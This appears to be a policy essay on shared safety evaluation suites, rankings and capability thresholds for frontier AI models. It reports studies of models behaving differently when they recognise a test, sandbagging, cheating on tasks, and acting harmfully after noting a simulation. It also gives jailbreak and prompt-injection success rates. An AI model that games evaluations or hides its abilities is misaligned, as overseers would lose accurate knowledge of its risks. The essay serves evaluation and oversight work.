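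Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research linking models' statements that they are being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also describes experiments in which models' willingness to comply with harmful requests changed when researchers altered the models' internal signals of being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little effect when reasoning models said they were being tested.

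Awareness that an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of one of its cyber incidents. Both sometimes took harmful actions, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. The models were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

Most of this research is about propensity, and a model that behaves well during a test might still show its full capabilities. However, Li and colleagues cite research showing that language models can strategically underperform, though it is much less clear how often frontier models do so without instruction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists these limits to its own assessment: models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, and evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes.

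*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Declining seems better than publishing a reassuring score, but a suite that developers must pass before release would need a rule for such cases.

### Behaviour that changes over a conversation

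Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argued that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of a model's propensity to cause harm, so its advice is most relevant to testing safeguards.

One of its main criticisms is that single-prompt tests miss how behaviour changes over a conversation. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company points out that people get harmful information by making each request go a little further than the last, so a good first reply does not guarantee a good fifth one. A developer that optimised for a single-prompt suite could therefore improve a model's first reply without improving later ones.

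Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal the plan. Anthropic recommends that another AI model play the user and react to each answer, and that the tested model fail if it responds inappropriately at any point.

This is a much stricter standard than judging one reply. If a model had a 97% chance of responding well to each message, independently of the others, it would get through ten messages without a failure only 74% of the time.

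Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with both single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Depending on the model, single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 8% and 88%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the gap was wide enough for single-prompt tests to rank leading models in the wrong order.

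Single-prompt tests may overstate how much a model would help a novice. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators mostly give models complete instructions in one message, while real users often leave out details. A capability suite therefore needs both complete expert prompts, to find the upper limit, and realistic conversations, to estimate what a novice could achieve.

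Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates, because a model can score well by refusing harmless questions too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) index, launched in December, therefore measures both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Automatic marking creates another target. According to Business Standard, an AI judge may pass an answer because it includes a warning, even if the answer also contains harmful information. A developer that trained a model against such a judge might get more warnings without safer answers.

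### How well the defences work

No single defence covers all of these problems.

| Defence | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden items | Memorised answers | Weak elicitation, and removal of a whole topic's facts |
| Rotating tasks | Leaked items and tuning to an old version | Practice on the general format |
| Independent elicitation | Poor harnesses, superficial unlearning and some sandbagging | Abilities that the evaluators fail to bring out |
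| Several unlike tests | Narrow removal and practice on one format | A model that sandbags on all of them |

Withholding some questions is the most familiar defence, but the 122 questions withheld from WMDP show its limits. After unlearning, scores on them fell along with the public scores, so an evaluator using only those questions would have concluded that unlearning had worked, even though light retraining can undo it. To detect this, the evaluator would have needed to retrain the model or give it a different kind of task.

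Independent elicitation therefore seems the most valuable defence where a developer wants a low score. An outside team with permission to fine-tune the model can train it briefly on harmless practice items and see whether hidden ability returns. A large jump in the score would be reason to distrust the original result, whether the cause was unlearning, sandbagging or a poor harness. The practice items should not teach the tested skill, because the training could then create the ability the team is looking for.

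Evaluators also need to read what the model did. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and recommends AI tools that help people review the full records. Test designers can look for weaknesses beforehand. R&D World describes BenchJack, a University of California, Berkeley researcher's scanner that checks how easily an agent could exploit a benchmark.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting each test's results alongside a measure of how easily models can recognise it as a test. Their software works with Inspect, so evaluators who already use that framework could add it fairly easily. More realistic tests would help, but keeping the questions secret would not help on its own, since a model can recognise an unfamiliar question as a test from its style.

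Preventing selective testing requires rules about submission. Singh and colleagues want the arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions each company can test, for example to three at a time. The custodian of a hazard suite may not be able to publish every score, but could give them all to a regulator and retest the version that the developer releases.

A rule could also require a developer to act on the highest hazard score among its serious release candidates. The developer would then gain nothing by testing extra versions in search of a low score. However, developers might test less often under this rule, so they would need separate practice items during training.

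### A shared target or a choice of targets

The Goodhart effect is a valid objection to a common suite, because every developer would face the same tests and could learn to get the scores it wants. But developers can already choose their own tests, and outsiders may never learn which ones they ran and didn't report.

Suppose each of five reasonable tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability, independently of the others. A developer that runs all five and reports only the most favourable result has a 67% chance of getting at least one that makes the model look safe. Now suppose a common suite includes all five, and the developer must add safeguards if the model reaches the threshold on any two. The suite would miss the danger less than 1% of the time. If each test also had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the suite would flag about 8% of harmless models.

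Optimisation would make the suite worse, but only a large decline would remove this advantage. Even if each test's chance of missing the danger rose from 20% to 50%, the suite would miss it about 19% of the time. The suite's miss rate would reach 67% only if each test missed the danger about 77% of the time.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the tests fail independently. All five could understate a model's capability if the model recognised and sandbagged on each of them, or if the harness handled tools badly in every test. Five question sets on the same subject would offer little more protection than one. The tests should therefore differ in format and in the skill they measure, and at least one team should do its own elicitation.

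Developers should still run their own tests, because their staff may notice a risk that the suite's designers overlooked. These tests should be able to add to the case for safeguards, but a good result on a test the developer chose should not cancel a bad one on the common suite.

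## Why developers resist being ranked

Once several models have been tested on the same suite, anyone with the scores can rank them. Developers welcome rankings when they expect to do well, and some have put a lot of effort into their place on Chatbot Arena. A public ranking of dangerous capabilities is less attractive because it could alarm customers or bring in regulators. Outsiders have already started ranking developers on safety.

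### Three public rankings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has graded developers since 2024. For its summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. The resulting *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and fails xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

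Small differences can change a grade. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and its grade appears as a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text. If five experts graded each area, two of them could have raised its score to 2.3 by grading OpenAI one step higher in a single area.

The area most relevant to dangerous capabilities is risk assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. The grade measures how well a company tests its models, so a company with a very dangerous model could get an A for testing it thoroughly. The experts found that no company had run uplift studies on the flagship models they considered.

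FAR.AI, a research non-profit, instead ranks models by how hard it is to defeat their safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI combined known jailbreak techniques into new attacks and looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyber. It then estimated what an attacker with the same software would spend to find one. The organisation's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives these results from 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model:

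| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The zeros do not prove that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. Even if each random attack had a 0.3% chance of working, all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time. Skilled attackers would also do better than random search, which found only 63 of the jailbreaks for Grok and 18 of those for Gemini. The leaderboard does not measure how much a model could help an attacker who had defeated its safeguards.

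A single rank for Google would hide how much its models' results vary in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. Most of the tracker's benchmarks concern behaviour or resistance to attack, and the order of the models changes from one benchmark to another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the worst for cheating on tasks, but two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica reports that these attacks compromised the two models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

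Gray Swan has ties to some of the companies it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises testing services for developers, including comparisons with "peer models". *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* introduces the firm's co-founder as an OpenAI board member. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan to develop 12 of the benchmarks and still had the model most vulnerable to prompt injection.

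None of these rankings shows which model has the most dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI's platform comes closer, since it scores capability separately from safety.

### What developers have said

There is little public evidence of how developers view being ranked. The clearest objection comes from Mistral, which received the lowest score in the Future of Life Institute's index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral said the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. It argued that businesses using its open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need, and that a handful of companies should not privately decide what is safe for everyone.

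The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, has been more positive about outside testing. It describes how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and add expertise. A developer can accept such checks on its own claims and still object to a public comparison with its competitors.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. They may have objected to the index, or they may have lacked staff or interest. Neither FAR.AI's account of its leaderboard nor iAfrica's report on the tracker includes replies from the developers ranked.

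Most of the other reasons for developers' reluctance are inferred from their incentives, though developers may have said more in consultation responses, terms of service or system cards.

### How well the objections hold up

Mistral's complaint has some merit. One of the index's indicators is whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is very hard to do with a model that anyone can download. But Mistral also lost marks for having no published safety framework, which a company can publish even if it releases open weights.

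A capability test could avoid much of this problem by running every model with its safeguards off. Evaluators could test each company's safeguards separately and report how easily users can remove them. A business that adds its own controls would still learn what the underlying model can do.

Developers might also worry that a ranking would direct attackers to the most capable or least protected model. This concern is reasonable, since an attacker who reads FAR.AI's results knows to try Grok 4.5 before Claude Fable 5. But the ranking probably saves attackers little, because they could find a universal jailbreak for Grok for $58, and FAR.AI says some of the techniques were available on public forums. Buyers and regulators learn more from the ranking because they are less likely to run hundreds of attacks themselves.

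The concern is more serious for a ranking of dangerous capability. A developer can fix weak safeguards on a model it hosts, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. If a custodian found that one open-weight model was much better than the others at planning pathogen experiments, naming it could help attackers for as long as copies remained online.

Legal liability is another possible motive. After an attack, victims' lawyers could cite a poor ranking as evidence that the developer knew its safeguards were weak. A company that sells shares might also have to consider whether it needed to tell investors about a very bad result. But developers already create this kind of evidence, as OpenAI did when it placed its GPT-6.2 models at the Critical level. Claimants also look beyond published scores. The Future of Life Institute mentions a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI removed safeguards over time.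 Avoiding a ranking would therefore remove one piece of evidence but not the underlying risk. A developer that acted promptly on a bad score might also be easier to defend than one that never sought a comparison.

Developers could face competition law problems if they ran the ranking themselves. Exchanging scores for unreleased models would reveal their product plans to one another, and using that information to coordinate releases or prices could break the law. An independent custodian could reduce this risk by giving each developer only its own score before release. The suite therefore needs careful design, but competition law is not a general reason to oppose publishing results for models already on sale.

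Timing probably matters more commercially. Developers normally choose when to announce a model and how to present its results, but a ranking could put a worrying score in the headlines on launch day. Governments might also react to the score. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. The institute does not suggest that a ranking prompted the order, but the case shows that a developer can face heavy costs when officials consider its model dangerous.

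A ranking can also be unfair because it is out of date. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, and by December Gray Swan was testing Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4. A developer that had fixed its safeguards in between would reasonably want a new test. Custodians can address both problems by publishing results at release and dating each one.

The hardest objection to answer is that a high capability score can be a sign of both danger and quality. Suppose Model A scores 85% on a common cyber suite and Model B scores 60%. A company looking for flaws in its own software would prefer A for the same skills that would make a regulator worry more about it. If A's developer advertised that it ranked first, B's developer would have a reason to improve its model's hacking skills, so the ranking could encourage the capability it was meant to monitor.

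Safeguard rankings do not have this ambiguity, so they are better suited to public competition. But they can mislead anyone who ignores capability, so readers need both safeguard and capability results.

### Whether rankings change conduct

Kolter hopes that Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. It is too new to tell whether it will, but the Future of Life Institute has published its index several times. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the index's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half the companies had taken part, after showing little or no interest at first.

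Participation is weak evidence of safer conduct. Answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, so companies have a reason to fill it in even if they change nothing else. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, celebrated five leading companies joining the survey for the first time. That was five of the eight companies graded (63%), according to Fortune (2025). In 2026, five of nine responded (56%).

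The grades have moved in both directions. Meta got an F in 2024 and xAI a D−, according to the United Nations University. Both had a D in December 2025. By July 2026, Meta had risen to a D+ and xAI had dropped to an F. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C. Small changes may reflect differences in the grading rather than in the companies' practices, because the 2026 edition added two indicators and a new expert joined the panel.

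Meta's improvement is the best argument for the index. The company published a more detailed safety framework and carried out more internal and external evaluations. But according to the index, companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States, so Meta might have made the same changes without being graded.

However, the experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic still ranked first. When every leading company relaxes its commitments, a ranking gives the leader little reason to restore its own, because it only has to stay ahead of the others. A fixed standard would help, but the index does use absolute grades, and the leaders' low grades did not prevent them from weakening or abandoning their pledges.

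FAR.AI could provide better evidence by repeating its attacks on later models, including the attacks it kept private. If Grok's successor resisted only the published attacks, xAI would probably have patched those particular weaknesses. If it also resisted the private ones, xAI would probably have improved its safeguards more generally. FAR.AI would still need to show that xAI had responded to the leaderboard rather than to customers, regulators or an incident.

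### Why evaluators depend on developers

An outsider can rank released models with ordinary customer access, but needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or one without safeguards. Developers therefore have considerable influence over who evaluates their models and how well.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. Under the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

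Evaluators may also lack information about the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on the European Commission's access powers, cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR had limited information about the model and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging". If another developer had given METR better access, METR would have been better able to find hidden abilities in that developer's model, and a comparison with o3 could have made the more open company look worse.

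Evaluators have reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR has disclosed that it has this incentive because it works with unreleased models and uses companies' products for free. It takes no other payment from AI companies and controls its own research methods, but a ranking would put more pressure on its independence than a report on a single model. The company in last place could refuse to let the evaluator test its next model, and the evaluator might then have to leave that company out of future rankings.

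Dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them, may also make staff at the companies more hesitant to help outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026. Two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

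The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has proposed minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It calls for all frontier developers to embed independent evaluators under conditions that include:

- Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings.
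- Each developer should use several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and about the terms of their work.

Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, would have trouble meeting the letter's rule on other business because it already helps promote Anthropic's products to companies. Accenture might comply if that work counted as insignificant, but the letter does not define "significant" in this rule.

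Several evaluators have also adopted the Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they disclose the conditions of each evaluation and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio revealed in an AEF-1 disclosure that its test of Astra had been shortened and rushed, though the standard did not get SecureBio more time.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 is too weak because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), objects that the Forum's members share funders and staff with the industry they assess. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

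Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A rule against hiring anyone with industry experience could exclude many of the people who know how to elicit a model's capabilities. A ban on pending job offers from the developer under test would exclude far fewer of them and address a more immediate conflict of interest.

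Disclosure rules do less to address Bak-Coleman's point about future access. An evaluator can list its clients and donors, but the list won't show whether the evaluator softened a finding to get invited back. Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers create a pooled fund, which would reduce evaluators' financial dependence on developers but not give them a right to test the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A guaranteed right of access would be especially valuable for a ranking, because a developer could not avoid last place by refusing to take part.

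### Alternatives to a league table

A custodian can compare models without publishing an exact order. Suppose five models take a suite of 200 questions and score 74%, 71%, 68%, 48% and 45%. The 95% interval around each score extends 6 or 7 points either way, so chance could easily account for the order of the top three. The custodian could publish the results in several ways:

| Format | What the public would see |
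|---|---|
| League table | P 74%, Q 71%, R 68%, S 48%, T 45% |
| Bands | P, Q and R: high; S and T: medium |
| Anonymous results | Three of five models scored above 60%; the highest scored 74% |
| Disclosure to regulators only | All five models took the suite |

Bands would tell buyers and officials most of what they need to know, and no developer could advertise a three-point lead. The main problem is at the boundaries, as OpenAI's disputed C+ shows. If the high band began at 70%, R would be in a lower band than Q despite an almost identical score. The custodian could label such a model "medium to high" when its interval crosses the boundary. It should also set the bands before testing, so that developers cannot lobby to move a boundary once they know their scores.

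Anonymous results would be useful for tracking the field while a test is new. MLCommons already does this for benchmarks in development. Withholding the names would give attackers less help in choosing a model, but it would also give buyers less help. If only a few companies took part, readers could probably guess some of the names.

Giving results only to regulators would protect hazardous details and reduce developers' worries about publicity, much as the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers do. But outsiders could not check the custodian's work or know whether the regulator had ignored a serious warning. Delayed publication might be a better compromise for results that show weak safeguards on a hosted model. The custodian could tell the developer and regulator immediately, then publish after 90 days, by which time the developer should have fixed the problem.

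The custodian could also combine these formats. For each released model, it could publish one band for capability and another for safeguards, and give regulators the exact scores and any hazardous details.

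## Whether common tests help without common thresholds

A published score, whether exact or in a band, changes what a developer does only if the developer follows a rule for responding to it. The rule might be a numerical threshold, a written standard that experts have to interpret, or a law. If two companies get the same score on the same test but follow different rules, the public can compare their results but is not equally protected.

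OpenAI's decisions on cyber risk show how much judgement can be involved in acting on a score. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company then began planning as though each new model could reach the High level in its framework. OpenAI had been unable to rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, but on 1 September 2026, after more evaluations, it concluded that the model had them.

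OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage of development, and that the company has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A score from a common suite would be one piece of evidence in such an argument.

### Six companies' cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 cyber report sets out its six members' thresholds as of that January. The table shortens them and leaves out Microsoft's two lower levels. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

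| Firm | The model reaches the threshold if it... | Words that leave room |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | gives a moderately skilled attacker material help, beyond other public research or tools, to find new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | "material" |
| Anthropic | significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | "significantly", "sophisticated" |
| Google DeepMind | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | "sufficient", "severe" |
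| Meta | automatically takes over a well-protected corporate network, automatically finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them, or enables scams that cause widespread economic damage | "best-practice-protected", "widespread" |
| Microsoft | High: gives a low-to-medium skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: does the same for a low-skilled attacker exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enables experts to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | "meaningful" |
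| OpenAI | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Critical: develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a goal | "reasonably", "many" |

Some of these entries may be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, although it still used the High and Critical levels for its GPT-6.2 models. Meta's entry may predate its more detailed framework.

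The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two thresholds: significant help to people with little expertise, and attacks that a model carries out from start to finish on its own. The second is easier to find in the table, where Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all refer to automation. Only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is, and Amazon's attacker understands hacking about as well as an undergraduate. The frameworks generally neglect highly skilled groups such as state hacking teams, so a model that doubled such a team's speed might not cross any threshold written for novices.

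The Forum acknowledges that because "significant" is ambiguous, developers have to judge how much help is acceptable, which may make companies harder to compare. There is also little agreement on what counts as good security, so two companies could disagree about whether a test network was hardened. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and points out that models might help human attackers enormously before they could automate an attack.

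Even the list of thresholds depends on who compiles it. The Forum includes a cyber threshold for Anthropic, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, in which the company said the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear and committed only to investigating the capability.

METR compared the policies of twelve companies. All twelve included safeguards for released models, but only nine had capability thresholds. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none, so a bad result on a common suite would not have crossed any threshold in their policies.

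The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at its High level, and also during development for a model at its Critical level. Meta's policy was to stop developing a model at its critical level if the company could not reduce the risk. METR counted eight companies with conditions for halting development, but four have since weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

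### One set of results under three frameworks

Here are some invented results for a model that has taken a common cyber suite with its safeguards off.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Solved 92% |
| Range with a weakly defended network | Finished in 8 of 10 attempts |
| Range with a fully patched, well-protected network | Finished in 0 of 20 attempts |
| Search for new vulnerabilities in popular software | Found and exploited six without human help; a skilled team would have needed about two weeks for each |
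| Uplift study in which moderately skilled volunteers try to exploit a new vulnerability | 12 of 30 succeeded with the model, 10 of 30 with the best public tools, and 2 of 30 with web search alone |

Three companies could reasonably read these results as follows, using the wording in the two comparisons above.

| Framework | Reading of the evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, because the model automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Adequate safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
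| Meta | Below the critical level, because the model failed on the protected network and Meta's zero-day scenario concerns flaws that would take experts a month or more to find | No duty to stop development; other measures depend on how far the model helps towards these outcomes |
| Amazon | Probably below the threshold, because the model helped volunteers little more than public tools did | No additional cyber safeguards required |

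All three companies have the same evidence and could describe their tests in the same way. They reach different conclusions because OpenAI asks what the model can automate, Meta asks whether it can cause a particular disaster, and Amazon asks how much it adds to what attackers already have.

Developers may also require different amounts of proof. The volunteers' success rate was 40% with the model and 33% with public tools, a difference of 7 points. With 30 volunteers in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −18 to +31 points, so the study neither demonstrates a material benefit nor rules one out. Amazon's framework calls for safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed the threshold. If Amazon instead acted whenever it could not rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did with Astra, the same study would justify safeguards.

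The same doubt applies to the OpenAI reading, because 20 failures on the protected network do not rule out occasional success. A company that required confidence that the model was below the Critical level might ask for more attempts before release.

### The baseline problem in biology

Companies agree more closely on biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which lists company thresholds as of May 2025, finds that the six firms all ask, with slight variations, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also consider help to highly skilled people, and Anthropic does so for state programmes.

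The brief recommends using this threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards, because an attacker who has advice may still lack a laboratory or dangerous materials. Amazon and Meta partly account for such practical difficulties by asking whether people could do the work reliably or consistently.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the comparison. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compared its models with online resources from 2023. Amazon and Meta used what was publicly available at the time of the assessment. Suppose 30% of novices complete a safe substitute task with a new model. (The figures are invented.)

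| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 5% | 25 points |
| Online resources from 2023 | 8% | 22 points |
| Public tools today, including released models | 27% | 3 points |

Even if every company agreed that an uplift of 10 points was "significant", the model would cross the threshold under the first two baselines and fall well short under the third. A common threshold therefore has to specify the baseline as well as the amount of uplift.

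A moving baseline is useful for judging what one release adds. But if each company's model helps novices only slightly more than the previous company's, the models may all stay below the threshold even as novices become far more capable. A baseline fixed at a particular year avoids this problem, though the Frontier Model Forum worries that it may be too inflexible in the long run. A fixed baseline would also be hard to recreate, since the organisers would have to keep volunteers away from AI-written answers in ordinary search results. Google DeepMind's later policy, quoted by METR, compares expected harm with a world without generative AI, which would be similarly hard to recreate.

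A common suite could report uplift against both a fixed and a current baseline. Each company could then apply its own rule, and readers could see whether the choice of baseline changed the outcome.

### What tests can do without an agreed threshold

Common tests would still be useful even if companies never agreed on thresholds. Researchers could follow the whole field's progress instead of one company's. They could also check claims such as "this model is no more capable than our last one". Regulators could apply their own thresholds to the results.

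Common scores would also show differences in how cautious developers are. If Developer A's model scores 78% and A says it needs no extra safeguards, while Developer B adds safeguards to a model that scores 71%, customers and officials can ask A to explain. Without the common test, people outside the companies would not have known to ask. A may have a good answer, such as that its model is weak in the skill that matters most to attackers.

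Without common thresholds, people could mistake a shared test for a shared standard. A company could announce that its model had "completed the industry safety suite", and many readers would assume that the model had passed. If the suite had no pass mark, the company could make this claim whatever the model scored. Participation could also reduce pressure for legislation by suggesting that companies had already agreed on what was safe.

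Another objection is that decisions need more evidence than a test can provide. The Frontier Model Forum says a single evaluation is unlikely to show conclusively whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. It recommends combining several evaluations with other evidence, but admits the right combination is still unclear. It takes the same view in biology.

A simple calculation shows why several results help. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They give it a test that flags 85% of models above the threshold and 20% of those below. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to

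0.30 × 0.85 ÷ (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 65%

A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to about 89%. One company might add safeguards at 65% and another might wait for 89%, so the two could agree completely about the evidence and still make different decisions.

This objection is a reason not to make one score decisive, and a suite can contain several quite different tests. The risk of false reassurance is more serious, but the custodian can reduce it by banning claims that a model has "passed" and publishing each developer's own threshold decision and safeguards beside the scores. Under those conditions, common tests seem worth having before any agreement on thresholds.

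### Thresholds tied to a benchmark score

A developer could leave much less room for interpretation by writing a score into its framework. METR says that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely on quantitative benchmarks much more heavily than most other developers.

xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, allows release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, which xAI developed with SecureBio. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, the honesty test that Concordia uses. For cyberattacks, xAI gave no number. It relied on outside assessments that its models were less capable than a human professional, and concluded that its basic refusal policy was enough.

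Magic's policy also describes levels of real-world harm in numbers. One is at least a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. This is more precise than "significant", but Magic would still have to estimate the cost with and without its model, and no ordinary benchmark measures that directly.

A numerical threshold is easy to check and hard to reinterpret after a disappointing result. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy, arguing that they give it important flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still developing. That flexibility could also let a company under commercial pressure dismiss an awkward result.

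Numbers can also give a false sense of precision. A model that answers 4 of 100 restricted questions meets xAI's limit of less than 1 in 20, but the 95% confidence interval for its true answer rate runs from about 1% to 10%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, xAI would need to ask at least 59 representative questions, even if the model answered none of them.

The limit on restricted answers also tests safeguards rather than the model's knowledge. METR's comparison found commitments to full elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance in testing, in seven policies, but not in xAI's or Magic's. A strict threshold is much less reassuring without that commitment.

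Once every new model passes a test, the test is saturated, and a developer can no longer use a threshold such as 70% to identify which models need stronger safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that all publicly described biology benchmarks had rapidly saturated, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. It was unclear what this implied for real biological risk, because the tests left out many practical complications.

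A common rule could still use scores in one direction only. A score above the threshold would require stronger safeguards unless the developer gave a regulator convincing evidence that they were unnecessary. A score below the threshold would not prove that the model was safe. The rule would name a version of the test and expire when the custodian replaced that version, so that somebody had to set the threshold again.

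### A common standard for biological safeguards

Companies might find it easier to agree on how to judge safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how they should strengthen as models improve. It makes seven recommendations:

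1. Developers should report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which they block harmless prompts.
2. They should report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. They should assess the safeguards in each major form in which they offer the model, instead of once per model.
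4. They should specify how requirements become stricter as biological uplift increases within a single capability tier.
5. They should explain how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings.
6. As models become more scientifically capable, developers should introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers.
7. If they relax restrictions for those researchers, they should add other oversight to compensate.

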